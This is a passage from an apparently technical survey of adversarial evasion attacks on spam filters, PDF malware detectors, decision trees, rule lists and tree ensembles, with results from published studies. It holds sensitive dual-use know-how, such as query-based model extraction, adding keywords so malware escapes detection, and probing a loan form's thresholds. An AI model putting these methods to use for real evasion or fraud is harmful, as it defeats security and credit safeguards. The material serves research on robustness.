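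Tanay and Griffin also constructed a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Every image has random noise in its left half, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. After training on 5,000 images of each class, the classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. Following its gradient to the decision boundary turns the right half grey, and going further turns it the other class's colour, so an attacker can change the label only by changing what the image shows. They admit that the task is artificial, but it shows that linearity alone doesn't produce adversarial examples.

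They explain that the boundary can tilt until it lies close to the data. Suppose one feature is 0 in one class and 1 in the other, and a second feature is 0 in every training example. The scores x₁ − 0.5 and x₁ + 10x₂ − 0.5 both classify this data perfectly. Under the first score, every example is an L2 distance of 0.5 from the boundary. Under the second, the distance is 0.5 ÷ √101, or about 0.05, because the attacker can use a feature that never varied in training. A test on ordinary data would not reveal the difference. Regularisation helps because it penalises the useless weight of 10. With strong regularisation, the classifier approaches one that assigns each input to the class with the nearer average.

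The attacks also look different on the two kinds of model. On handwritten digits, the change that fools a linear classifier is visible and resembles the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7, while the change that fools a deep image network is too faint to see and looks like noise. Tanay and Griffin conclude that the way linear classifiers are fooled cannot explain the way deep networks are.

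In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) directly tested the assumption behind the linear explanation. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at their edges, and they devised a way to find every piece along a straight line between two inputs. They found many pieces between an image and its adversarial counterpart, whereas the strict form of the explanation implies that both lie on the same piece. In one set of comparisons on ordinarily trained networks, the line towards the adversarial example crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as a line in a random direction.

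A network might still be nearly linear if neighbouring pieces had similar slopes. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way, and found that they differed by more than 250% on average. They also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces over the same distance, so the more robust networks were more linear. They leave open whether the linearity causes the robustness.

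The distance formulas are exact for any linear classifier, so these objections don't affect them. The objections do weaken the inference from linear models to deep ones. The one-step attack works on both, but that doesn't show that both have the same weakness or are equally easy to evade.

### Early attacks on spam filters

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues studied naive Bayes, then the standard method for filtering spam. A naive Bayes filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and weights the word by the logarithm of the ratio. A word four times as common in legitimate mail as in spam lowers the spam score by about 1.4. The filter adds up the weights and compares the total with a threshold, so it is a linear classifier.

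Dalvi and colleagues treated filtering as a game with penalties for each side. In their simplest version, the spammer gains 20 points for every spam message that gets through and loses one point for each word added, so the spammer can add up to 20 words without a net loss. The spammer knows the filter completely and adds the words that most strongly suggest legitimate mail. In a second version, the penalty depends on the length of the added words, with a limit of 200 characters. In a third, the spammer may only replace words with synonyms from a dictionary database.

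They ran these attacks on messages from a linguistics mailing list, of which 2,412 were legitimate and 481 were spam. They also built a filter that anticipates the attack. For each incoming message, it estimates which spam messages the attacker would have disguised to look exactly like this one, and counts their probability as evidence of spam. With the cost of blocking a legitimate message set at ten times that of missing a spam message, the filters missed the following numbers of the 481 spam messages:

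| Attack | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the filter that anticipates the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Adding up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter caught about four-fifths of the spam before the attack and none after the spammer added up to 20 words. The filter built to anticipate the attack did as well as the ordinary one had done on unaltered mail, except when the spammer used synonyms. But each side knew the other's costs, and the improved filter was built with exact knowledge of the spammer's strategy, so these results are close to the best a defender could hope for.

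In the word-adding version, neither side gained a lasting advantage when both kept adapting. Once words typical of legitimate mail appeared in a lot of spam, they stopped helping spam get past the filter, so the spammer dropped them. They then became typical of legitimate mail again, and the spammer went back to them. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels.

Real spammers rarely know a filter's weights, but they can send messages to a test account and see which ones the filter blocks. Lowd and Meek (2005) show in *Adversarial Learning* that when the features are continuous, an attacker can recover nearly the whole model this way. Starting from a spam message, the attacker changes one feature at a time to match a legitimate message until the label flips. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. The attacker adjusts it to find an input very close to the boundary,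 then measures how far each other feature has to move from there to flip the label. The larger a feature's weight, the less it has to move. The number of queries grows only moderately with the number of features.

The attacker then changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, because changing any other feature would cost more for the same effect. This is the L1 attack from the formula, with each change weighted by its cost.

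Words in an email are either present or absent, which makes recovering the model much harder. Lowd and Meek proved that even finding which features can ever affect the label is computationally intractable in general. But the attacker doesn't need to know which features matter. Their method starts from a legitimate message and moves it toward the desired spam. Each step removes one difference between the two or replaces two differences with one, as long as the message still gets past the filter. They proved that the final message never has more than twice the minimum number of changes to the desired spam.

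They trained two linear filters, a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy model (a form of logistic regression), on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the simulated attacker could work only with lists of ordinary English words. Given a list of 23,000 words, the attacker evaded the naive Bayes filter with a median of 23 word changes and 261,000 queries, and the maximum entropy filter with 10 changes and 119,000 queries. With only the 1,000 most common words, the median number of changes rose to 34 and 12, but the median number of queries fell to 25,000 and 10,000. More than half of the attacks came within 17% of the smallest possible number of changes.

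The attack failed to get started in 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against maximum entropy, because it never found a word that made a difference. Lowd and Meek expected a real spammer to get around this by also changing the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages. Even 10,000 test messages are a lot to send, but Lowd and Meek point out that an attacker who knows something about spam could manage with far fewer.

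They attribute the difference to the filters' weights. The maximum entropy filter had more large weights, so an attacker could evade it with fewer changes, much as with model B. Both filters had far too many features for a person to read, so the comparison does not test how readability affects evasion. But it shows that two linear classifiers trained on the same mail can differ by a factor of two or more in how many words an attacker must change.

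### Malicious PDF files

Biggio and colleagues applied gradient attacks to PDF malware in 2013. One target was a linear support vector machine, which is trained to leave as wide a margin as possible between the classes. Its inputs were counts of about 100 keywords in each file, such as those that mark embedded actions or page layouts. The researchers used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, and set the threshold so that the detector flagged only 0.5% of the harmless ones.

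The attacker could only add keywords, but adding 5 to 10 was almost always enough to evade the linear classifier, however strongly Biggio and colleagues regularised it. A linear classifier's gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the same keyword until its count reached the permitted maximum of 100, then moved on to the next best one. The first keyword was usually one that marks a file as arranged for fast viewing on the web, and an attacker can easily insert it.

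Hiding the model's weights made the attack succeed only slightly less often. In this second version, the attacker knew the features and the type of classifier, and trained a surrogate on 100 files labelled by the target. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, attackers relied largely on rules of thumb for making malicious files look harmless until optimised attacks proved more effective.

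Biggio and colleagues also attacked a small neural network with one hidden layer, which at first seemed much harder to evade than the linear classifier. They traced this to flat regions in the network's output, where the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled after a few steps. When they added the term that pulls a file towards known harmless examples, the attack evaded the network far more often. The same term made the attack on the linear classifier less efficient, because that attack already followed the most direct path.

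## Does a model without gradients escape attack?

The small neural network that Biggio and colleagues attacked looked robust only because the attack stalled in flat regions of the network's output. A decision tree's output is flat everywhere except at its thresholds, so a gradient attack has no gradient to follow.

The loan tree outputs 0 for "refuse" and 1 for "approve". The refused applicant has a debt ratio of 0.43 and an income of 42 thousand. The output stays at 0 until income reaches 60 thousand, where it jumps to 1. The gradient at the applicant's position is therefore zero, and projected gradient descent leaves the application unchanged however many steps it takes. A random starting point may land in a leaf that approves the loan, but the adversarial example is then found by chance, without any contribution from the gradient.

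### Gradient masking

The loan tree is a clear case of gradient masking because its gradients are useless to an attacker, yet a slightly lower debt ratio still gets the applicant approved.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how often this misleads researchers. It examined nine defences for image classifiers that were presented at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, as robust against white-box attackers, but without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some contained steps with no usable gradient, some added randomness that made the gradient change from one run to the next, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Attacks designed around these obstacles defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

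One of the six, thermometer encoding, closely resembles a tree. It replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of yes-or-no answers to whether it is above 0.1, above 0.2, and so on. Its designers reported that a network with this encoding kept 50% accuracy when every pixel could change by up to 0.031, about 8 brightness levels. Athalye and colleagues ran the network with the real encoding but computed the slopes as if each hard step were a gentle ramp. Accuracy fell to 1% when pixels could change by half that amount and to zero at the full amount. When the designers also trained the network on adversarial examples, they measured 80% accuracy, but the new attack cut this to 30%. A network trained on adversarial examples without the encoding kept 47%.

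This undermines Ding and colleagues' argument that a forest has no gradient for an attacker to approximate. Thermometer encoding has no gradient either, and the attacker only needs a smooth function that behaves roughly like the stepped one.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a gradient is masked: black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses, and the gradient attack fails even with an unlimited budget. A tree should show all of these signs under a gradient attack, so its accuracy under such an attack is not evidence of its evasion distance.

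### What each attack needs

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What guides the change |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed copy | The whole model | The slopes of a smooth imitation of it |
| Transfer | Similar training data, or the target's labels for the attacker's own inputs | The slopes of a surrogate |
| Finite differences | Scores | Differences in score between nearby inputs |
| Random or genetic search | Usually scores | Which random changes lower the score of the correct label |
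| Label-only | Labels | Where the label flips |

An attacker who has the whole tree can also work without gradients, by reading from the tree which conditions an input must meet to be classified differently. The code notebook *ART decision tree classifier attack* applies this method to a tree that recognises digits, often changing only one or two pixels.

Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, give tree ensembles a slope. They replace each condition "is x above v?" with a gradual version, which sends the input partly down both branches. The share that goes down the "above" branch is

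1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(x − v)/(τσ)))

Here σ is the feature's standard deviation in the training data, and τ, the temperature, sets how gradual the step is. Suppose τσ is 0.02 for the debt ratio and 10 for income. At the applicant's debt ratio of 0.43, the smoothed loan tree gives the high-debt branch a weight of 82% and the low-debt branch 18%. With the income conditions smoothed as well, the output is 0.26, and it rises to 0.31 if the debt ratio falls to 0.42. The attacker can follow this slope towards a lower debt ratio, and the real tree approves the loan once the ratio falls below 0.40.

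The temperature needs tuning. Too low a value leaves the copy nearly as flat as the original, and too high a value makes the copy so different that its adversarial examples don't work on the original. The best temperatures on three datasets ranged from 0.026 to 0.105. Castiglione and colleagues also added random noise to one feature at a time, because the attack could still get stuck on flat stretches of the smoothed trees.

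### Transfer from a surrogate

An attacker who can't see the model can work out the attack on a differentiable surrogate instead. In the classic study, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained a deep network, a logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same 50,000 handwritten digits. They then made adversarial examples for each model and tried them on all the others.

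The decision tree was the easiest model to evade, misclassifying between 47% and 89% of the adversarial digits, depending on which model they were made for. The deep network was the hardest, misclassifying between 1% and 38%. Of the digits made for logistic regression, the support vector machine misclassified 91% and the tree 87%. Lacking a gradient therefore did not protect the tree from an attacker who had the same training data.

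These rates don't measure evasion distance, though. The attack on logistic regression could change every pixel by a quarter of the full brightness range, which is easy to see. A tree that tests single pixels against thresholds might also fail under random noise of that size. Comparing the attack with such noise would show how much of the 87% is due to the surrogate's slopes. The changes made for the tree itself were about a tenth the size of the others, so the lower ends of the ranges may partly reflect weaker attacks.

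Most attackers don't have the target's training data, so Papernot and colleagues also trained surrogates from queries. The attacker starts with 100 digits, asks the target to label them and trains a first surrogate. The attacker then shifts each digit a little in a direction taken from the surrogate's gradient, asks for labels again and retrains. This doubles the number of digits each round, so the attacker later switches to shifting only a random sample. After about 3,600 queries, the surrogates gave the same label as the target on the following shares of test digits:

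| Target | Deep network as surrogate | Logistic regression as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 83% | 68% |
| Logistic regression | 83% | 79% |
| Support vector machine | 77% | 79% |
| Nearest neighbour | 82% | 71% |
| Decision tree | 49% | 42% |

The tree was much harder to imitate than the other models. Papernot and colleagues conclude that networks and logistic regression can serve as surrogates for every model they tested except trees. They suggest that the tree may be harder to imitate because it has no gradient, but nearest neighbour has no gradient either, and the surrogates copied it about as well as they copied the network.

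Papernot and colleagues also attacked two commercial services, run by Amazon and Google, that trained classifiers on data uploaded by customers. Using a logistic regression surrogate and 800 queries, they got Amazon's model to misclassify 96% of the altered digits and Google's to misclassify 89%. They later found in Amazon's documentation that its model was a logistic regression. Google had not disclosed its method.

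*Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020) found that adversarial examples transfer to tree-based models on data from body-worn sensors too. Examples made for a nearest-neighbour classifier fooled a decision tree 85% of the time, a random forest 90% and a deep network 77%.

### Attacks that use scores

If the target returns a confidence score, the attacker can estimate a slope by finite differences, changing each feature very slightly in turn and measuring how much the score moves. On trees this usually fails, as a gradient attack does, because a very small change rarely crosses a threshold. When Rajhans and Khawarev attacked their XGBoost phishing detector this way, neither four times as many queries nor ten times as many refinement steps helped. A random forest on the same task held up slightly less well, with an average accuracy of 0.92 across budgets. They attribute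 this to averaging many trees, which makes the boundary smoother.

Larger random changes do cross thresholds. Random search lowered the forest's average accuracy to 0.79 on the phishing data and to 0.18 on a set of network-intrusion records. Rajhans and Khawarev point out that anyone who tested XGBoost using only finite differences would wrongly conclude that it is highly robust.

Natural evolution strategies (NES), another way to estimate a slope, samples random points around the input and compares their scores. If the points are spread widely enough, some land on the other side of a threshold. Genetic search, which doesn't estimate a slope, keeps a population of altered inputs, favours those whose scores are closest to the attacker's goal, and combines and mutates them to produce the next generation. On a single tree, this search gets no guidance until a mutation reaches a leaf with a different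 score. An ensemble has many more thresholds and possible scores, so progress is easier to detect.

Castiglione and colleagues compared these attacks with their smoothed copy on XGBoost models for three datasets. Each feature could move by up to 20 percentile points, so an applicant with a median income could appear anywhere from the 30th to the 70th percentile. The table shows accuracy after each attack, with run times in seconds.

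| Attack | German Credit | Adult Salary | Breast Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 85% | 96% |
| Random noise | 73% | 45% | 85% |
| Smoothed copy | 42% (0.3 s) | 0.8% (2.9 s) | 8% (0.3 s) |
| NES | 41% (1.5 s) | 1.0% (4.4 s) | 9% (1.7 s) |
| Genetic search | 25% (90 s) | 0.8% (181 s) | 7% (19 s) |

The perturbation budget is large because it applies to every feature at once, and on the salary data random noise alone nearly halved the accuracy. But the attacks did far more damage than noise within the same budget, and two of them needed only the model's scores. On the credit data, genetic search also found many adversarial examples that the white-box attack missed despite its full access to the model, so the remaining 42% accuracy overstates the model's robustness. Djilani and colleagues likewise found that the length of a genetic search mattered mainly for XGBoost, random forests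 and one of their datasets, so a short search can make tree ensembles look more robust than they are.

### Attacks that use only labels

Suppose the bank's online form shows only "approved" or "refused". With a debt ratio of 0.43, an applicant finds that the form refuses an income of 42 and approves one of 90. The threshold must lie somewhere between, so the applicant tries the midpoint, 66, which the form approves. It then refuses 54, approves 60 and refuses 57. Each answer halves the interval. After nine trials the threshold lies between 59.91 and 60, an interval of less than 0.1, or $100. The number of halvings needed is

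log₂(starting interval ÷ precision) = log₂(48 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 8.9

Ten times the precision would take only three or four more trials. The applicant can find the debt-ratio threshold the same way. If the form approves a ratio of 0.20 at an income of 42, eight more trials locate the threshold at 0.40 to within 0.001. Without having seen the tree, the applicant now knows two ways to get the loan, one of which is to report a debt ratio just over 0.03 lower.

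Halving finds a point where the label changes, but not always the nearest one. The loan tree approves everyone above the threshold, but a larger tree may refuse, approve and refuse again as one feature rises. With many features, the attacker also has to choose which combination to change. *BOSH* (2019) describes an early method that takes a random walk along the decision boundary.

*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) turns the choice of direction into a problem that has slopes. The attacker picks a direction, measures the distance to the boundary by trial, and then searches for the direction with the shortest distance. On the loan tree, let one unit be 0.01 of debt ratio or $1,000 of income. The boundary is 3 units away if the applicant lowers only the debt ratio, and √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2, units away if the applicant also raises income by one unit for each unit the debt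 ratio falls. The distance changes smoothly between these two directions, so the attacker can estimate its slope and follow it to the shorter path. The attack worked on boosted trees as well as on image networks.

Labels carry less information than scores, so attacks that use only labels can be less efficient. Rajhans and Khawarev found that, within their query budget, a random search using scores did more damage to the random forest than a label-only boundary attack.

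### A recent attack on tables

*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi et al., 2025) adapts label-only attacks to tables that mix numbers and categories. The method first ranks the features by SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a prediction. It then makes growing random changes, mostly to the influential features, until the label flips. Next, it halves the gap between the last input that kept its label and the first that didn't. Finally, it moves features back towards their original values for as long as the label stays flipped. Every altered value must stay valid for its column.

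They tested eight models on five datasets with a fixed step size of 0.1 and at most ten iterations. The success rates against XGBoost and a single decision tree were:

| Dataset | XGBoost accuracy before attack | Success against XGBoost | Average iterations, XGBoost | Success against decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover type | 82.5% | 96.4% | 10 | 97.6% |
| Titanic survival | 79.6% | 100% | 6.4 | 100% |
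| Balance scale | 81.6% | 100% | 5.6 | 100% |
| Credit card approval | 80.3% | 95.8% | 10 | 95.7% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 77.2% | 100% | 7.3 | 100% |

Attacks on logistic regression and TabPFN, a transformer network for tables, succeeded just as often, at least 95% of the time on every dataset, so a missing gradient made no visible difference.

Kazoom and colleagues report success rates and iterations for each model, but neither measures the evasion distance. An attack could have a 100% success rate against both a tree and a network even if it had to change the inputs twice as much to fool the tree. The paper describes the number of queries as small, but ten iterations can't be counted as ten queries. The search for the boundary and the halving both use queries, the final refinement can need several for each feature, and computing SHAP values normally requires many model outputs.

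Some of the successful attacks may not be evasion. In the balance-scale data, the features are the weights on each side of a scale and their distances from the centre, and the label records which way it tips. Moving a weight can tip the scale the other way, which would make the classifier's new prediction correct. Similarly, changing a square on a finished tic-tac-toe board can change the result of the game. The credit and forest results are better evidence. On those datasets, the attack on XGBoost still failed on about 4% of the inputs after all ten iterations.

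A ranking of classifiers based on one weak attack is clearly unreliable, as results on the credit data show. Kazoom and colleagues also list results from a 2021 black-box attack by Agarwal and Ratha, which succeeded against a decision tree 32% of the time, a deep network 61% and a linear support vector machine 86%. By those figures, the tree looks about twice as hard to evade as the network, but the newer attack succeeded against a decision tree 96% of the time. The two studies trained different trees, with clean accuracies of 85% and 77%, so the change of attack may not explain the whole difference.

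### What the missing gradient costs the attacker

A missing gradient can still make evasion slower. In Castiglione and colleagues' tests on XGBoost, NES took about 1.5 to 5 times as long as attacking through a smoothed copy of the model, and genetic search took about 55 to 270 times as long. However, that slowdown comes from not having the model, and an attacker limited to scores or labels can't see a network's gradient either. The missing gradient itself is a smaller obstacle. An attacker with the whole model has to build a smooth copy, after which the attack took at most three seconds in these tests. An attacker without the model can't use finite differences and gets a poorer surrogate. In Papernot and colleagues' experiment, surrogates matched the tree on 49% of digits and the network on 83%.

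Athalye and colleagues argue that such delays do not count as robustness, so a model that takes ten seconds to attack is no safer than an equally robust one that takes one second. This is convincing when the delay comes from computation, which the attacker does in private and can buy more of. Queries are different because the model's owner can see, charge for or refuse them. A bank would probably notice nine applications from one person with incomes of 66, 54, 60 and so on, but an anonymous eligibility checker on its website would answer them all. Limiting queries would also protect a deep network behind the same form, so it is not a reason to prefer a tree.

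## How are rule lists, decision trees and tree ensembles evaded?

An attacker who has a single decision tree can find the smallest input change that flips its prediction by checking every leaf. An ensemble has too many combinations of leaves to check them all, but researchers have found shortcuts that work well on the ensembles people train in practice.

### Checking every leaf

Each condition on the path to a leaf limits the value of one feature. Together the conditions define a box, and every input inside the box reaches that leaf. In the loan tree, for example, one box holds all applicants with a debt ratio below 0.40 and an income of at least 30 thousand.

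In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measure how far an input is from each leaf's box. A feature already within the box's limits needs no change, and any other feature has to move to the nearer limit. These changes combine into one distance per leaf, and the evasion distance is the smallest among the leaves with a different label.

The tree refuses two applicants who both have a debt ratio of 0.43. One has an income of 42 and the other 25.

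| Leaf that approves the loan | Applicant with an income of 42 | Applicant with an income of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio below 0.40, income 30 or more | Lower the ratio by just over 0.03 | Lower the ratio by just over 0.03 and raise income by 5 |
| Debt ratio 0.40 or more, income 60 or more | Raise income by 18 | Raise income by 35 |

If 0.01 of debt ratio or $1,000 of income counts as one unit, the first applicant can reach approval by changing the debt ratio by 3 units or income by 18. The second applicant is closer to the upper leaf under the L-infinity distance (5 units versus 35) and under L1 (8 versus 35), but closer to the lower leaf under L0, because reaching it takes one false entry instead of two.

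The computation grows only in proportion to the size of the tree, and *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) notes that this kind of check works for any of the usual distances. The result is exact, so an attacker can use it to find the smallest change that evades the tree, and the tree's owner can use it to prove that no smaller change would work.

Quicker attacks on trees don't always find the nearest leaf. The attack in *ART decision tree classifier attack* starts at the input's own leaf, goes up one node and searches the other branch for a leaf with a different label. If the loan tree tests the debt ratio first, an applicant with an income of 42 has the leaf for incomes of 60 or more on the other branch. The attack would therefore raise income by 18 without changing the debt ratio, a change six times as large as necessary.

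### Why short rule lists are fragile

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, by Hsu, Chen and colleagues, contains a theorem about rule lists whose features are all yes-or-no items. It is easiest to follow on an example. Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 borrowers and uses this list:

| Rule | Decision | Borrowers who repaid | Borrowers who defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
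| Owns a home | Approve | 300 | 50 |
| Otherwise, has missed a payment before | Refuse | 50 | 300 |
| Otherwise | Approve | 250 | 50 |

The list misclassifies 150 of the 1,000 borrowers. An attacker who can change one entry per borrower can raise the error rate from 15% to at least 70%. Any defaulter whom the list refused can claim to own a home, and the first rule then approves the loan. Any good borrower who reached the last rule is refused if the attacker flips the entry for missed payments. With these changes, the list misclassifies all 650 borrowers without a home.

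In general, call the first rule's answer "negative" and the other answer "positive". The theorem guarantees that the error rate rises by at least

(n₊ − n̄₊) ÷ n

where n is the number of examples, n₊ is the number of positive ones, and n̄₊ is the number of positive ones that an earlier rule catches before the first rule with a positive answer. In the example this is (400 − 50) ÷ 1,000, or 35 percentage points. The true rise is larger because the formula is a minimum.

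The theorem assumes that every rule predicts the majority label of the examples it catches, that at least one possible input reaches the first positive rule, and that the attacker can make enough flips. If each rule has a single condition, one flip per input is enough. If rules have up to l conditions and the first positive rule is in position I, the attacker may need l + I − 1 flips. With two conditions per rule and the first positive rule in third position, the attacker may need four flips, which could mean changing most of the entries on a short form. The guarantee is therefore strongest for the shortest and most readable lists.

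This guarantee is weak when positives are rare. If only 1% of borrowers default, the guaranteed rise in error is at most one percentage point. Hsu and colleagues conclude that a rule list can have a low error under attack only if its ordinary error is low and the classes are very unequal in size.

The theorem also counts changes that no attacker would want. In the example, 250 of the new errors are good borrowers who change their records and are refused a loan as a result. Only the 300 refused defaulters benefit from changing theirs, which adds 30 points to the error rate. The theorem also keeps the original label for every altered record, because the correct one is unknown, even if the borrower has actually bought a home.

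Hsu and colleagues then tested sparse decision trees on three datasets: COMPAS, which concerns whether people are arrested within two years of release, and two sets of credit records, default-credit and FICO. For each dataset, they used a program to list every sparse tree that does nearly as well as the best one, a collection known as a Rashomon set. They attacked each tree separately, allowing one flip per record. The attack lowered accuracy by at least 60 percentage points for every tree except one default-credit tree, which it didn't affect. They don't explain the exception, but a tree that gave every applicant the same answer would behave this way.

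The way these trees are built helps explain the size of the drop. The penalty on extra leaves discourages conditions that lead to the same label either way. Neighbouring leaves therefore usually have opposite labels, and flipping the one condition that separates them changes an input's label. In the loan tree, likewise, every applicant can get the opposite answer by changing income alone.

A flip can be a large change, however. The researchers had turned all the data into yes-or-no columns, so "income below 60" might flip because of $1 or because of $50,000. A single flip may also describe an impossible person, such as someone who is under 25 but not under 30, and the paper mentions no rule against this. Nor did the test include a neural network on the same columns. It shows that small trees break easily when an attacker can rewrite one entry at will, but it doesn't show that they break more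 easily than deep networks. (The same paper proposes switching between near-equal models as a defence.)

### Why ensembles are harder to search

In an ensemble, an input reaches one leaf in every tree, and the sum of those leaves' values decides the label. With 200 trees of eight leaves each, there are 8²⁰⁰ ways to pick one leaf per tree, a number with 181 digits. Most of these combinations are impossible because their leaves have contradictory conditions, such as an applicant's income being both below 30 and above 60.

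Chen and colleagues show that the number of features matters as much as the number of trees. With two features, the thresholds of all the trees divide the plane into a grid of rectangles, and the attacker can check each one. For 200 trees of eight leaves, their formula gives a limit of roughly 10 million steps, which takes a computer little time. The limit grows very fast with each added feature, so it isn't useful for images, which have many features.

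Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Their proof starts from a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, where the task is to choose values that satisfy every clause in a list. A typical clause is "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". They turn each clause into a tree with three conditions and four leaves, which outputs 1 if the clause holds and −m if it fails, where m is the number of clauses. With 13 clauses, the outputs add up to 13 if all the clauses hold, but to at most 12 − 13 = −1 if any fails. Finding an input with a positive total therefore solves the puzzle.

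Solutions to NP-complete problems can be checked quickly, but no method can find them quickly in every case unless P = NP, which is an open question. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Each tree in the proof is small enough to read, and the difficulty comes entirely from adding up their outputs.

Some ensembles are easy to attack, though. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, point out that there is a fast, exact way to attack boosted trees with one condition each. Such an ensemble is an additive model, with one curve per feature. People can read an additive model one curve at a time, and an attacker with an L-infinity budget can attack it the same way, by finding each curve's lowest point within reach and adding up the results.

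### An exact attack and a fast one

For other ensembles, Kantchelian and colleagues write the search as an integer program, a list of equations and inequalities in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Software that solves such programs can rule out large groups of combinations without trying each one.

The loan tree shows how the translation works. Let d be 1 if the debt ratio is below 0.40, s be 1 if income is below 30, and t be 1 if income is below 60. Let lᵢ be 1 if the applicant reaches leaf i, with the leaves numbered 1 to 4 in the order of the original table (refuse, approve, refuse, approve).

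| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s ≤ t | An income below 30 is also below 60 |
| l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1 | The applicant reaches exactly one leaf |
| l₁ + l₂ = d | Leaves 1 and 2 require a debt ratio below 0.40 |
| l₁ ≤ s ≤ 1 − l₂ | Leaf 1 requires an income below 30, leaf 2 an income of 30 or more |
| l₃ ≤ t ≤ 1 − l₄ | Leaf 3 requires an income below 60, leaf 4 an income of 60 or more |
| l₂ + l₄ = 1 | The tree approves the loan |

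For the applicant with a debt ratio of 0.43 and an income of 42, the cost in units is

3d + 12s + 18(1 − t)

because it takes 3 units to bring the debt ratio below 0.40, 12 to bring income below 30 and 18 to raise it to 60. The cheapest solution is d = 1, s = 0 and t = 1, which leads to leaf 2 at a cost of 3.

An ensemble needs a set of leaf variables for each tree, but all the trees share the variables for the conditions. The last constraint requires the sum of the chosen leaves' values to fall on the other side of the threshold. An attacker can add constraints to keep the input realistic, such as requiring exactly one marital status box to be ticked.

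Kantchelian and colleagues also devised a faster attack for the L0 distance. At each step, it changes the one feature that moves the score furthest towards the other label, until the label flips. To find that feature, the attack goes through each tree once and records which leaves can be reached by changing a single feature, abandoning any path that would require a second change. Adding up the records from all the trees shows which feature to change and to what value. This avoids trying a value on each side of every threshold in the model and recomputing the whole ensemble each time, which is slow with a thousand trees. The attack can miss a better combination of changes because it chooses them one at a time, but it was fast enough to generate more than 11 million altered digits for training a hardened model.

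### Seven models compared

Kantchelian and colleagues used these attacks to compare seven models that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. They trained the models on 11,876 28-by-28-pixel images and measured evasion distances on 100 test images that every model classified correctly.

| Model | Error on test images | Evasion distance |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (1,000 trees of depth 4) | 0.25% | Exact |
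| Random forest (80 trees of depth up to 22) | 0.20% | Exact |
| Logistic regression with an L1 penalty | 1.5% | Exact |
| Logistic regression with an L2 penalty | 1.5% | Exact |
| Maximum of 30 linear scores for each class | 0.20% | Exact |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.25% | Best attack found |
| RBF support vector machine | 0.25% | Best attack found |

The two tree ensembles were the easiest models to evade under all four distances, despite being among the most accurate. Negligible changes were enough to evade them under L1 and L2. The RBF support vector machine, which scores an image by its similarity to stored training examples, was apparently the hardest to evade. The neural network and the maximum of linear scores were about equally hard to evade.

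For the neural network and the support vector machine, the researchers had to use gradient descent and a greedy search, which give only upper bounds on the distance needed to evade a model. Part of these two models' lead over the trees could therefore come from the attacks. That can't explain the whole result, because the linear models and the maximum of linear scores, whose distances are exact, were also harder to evade than the trees.

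One likely reason the trees did so badly is that they have so many thresholds, though Kantchelian and colleagues don't explain the result. A thousand trees of depth 4 can contain 15,000 conditions, or about 19 for each pixel. Many pixels will be very close to some threshold, and small steps across many thresholds can add up, much as small changes do in a linear model.

The logistic regression with an L1 penalty was much easier to evade than the one with an L2 penalty. An L1 penalty penalizes the sum of the absolute weights and drives many of them to zero, whereas an L2 penalty penalizes the sum of their squares and spreads the weight more evenly. Kantchelian and colleagues attribute the difference to the large weights that the L1 model keeps on a few pixels. Their explanation fits the earlier example of models A and B for an attacker who changes a few features a lot. It is less convincing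 for the L-infinity distance, because sparsity on its own should help against small changes to every pixel.

The comparison is strong evidence that lacking gradients does not make tree ensembles robust. But none of the seven models is a small tree, a rule list or a scorecard, and its neural network has only 150 hidden units.

### Why worst-case difficulty offers little protection

Tree ensembles are the easiest models to evade, even though evading them is NP-complete. The proof shows only that it is possible to construct an ensemble that is hard to search. Training algorithms choose conditions that separate the data, and the ensembles they produce are rarely that hard to search.

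Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, timed the exact integer program on ten datasets, with a limit of one minute per input. On XGBoost models, attacking 10,000 inputs took between 7.7 minutes and 3.7 hours, or about 0.05 to 1.3 seconds per input. Random forests took longer, and on six of the ten datasets the program reached a six-hour limit before trying all 10,000 inputs. Someone with a single target would still need little time.

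Attackers also face an easier task than the one in the proof. The hard part of that task is finding any input with the other label, but most attackers already have one. A spammer has legitimate emails, and a refused applicant may know someone whom the bank approved. The attacker then only has to move from that example towards the desired input, and can stop once the two are close enough, even if a closer input with that label exists.

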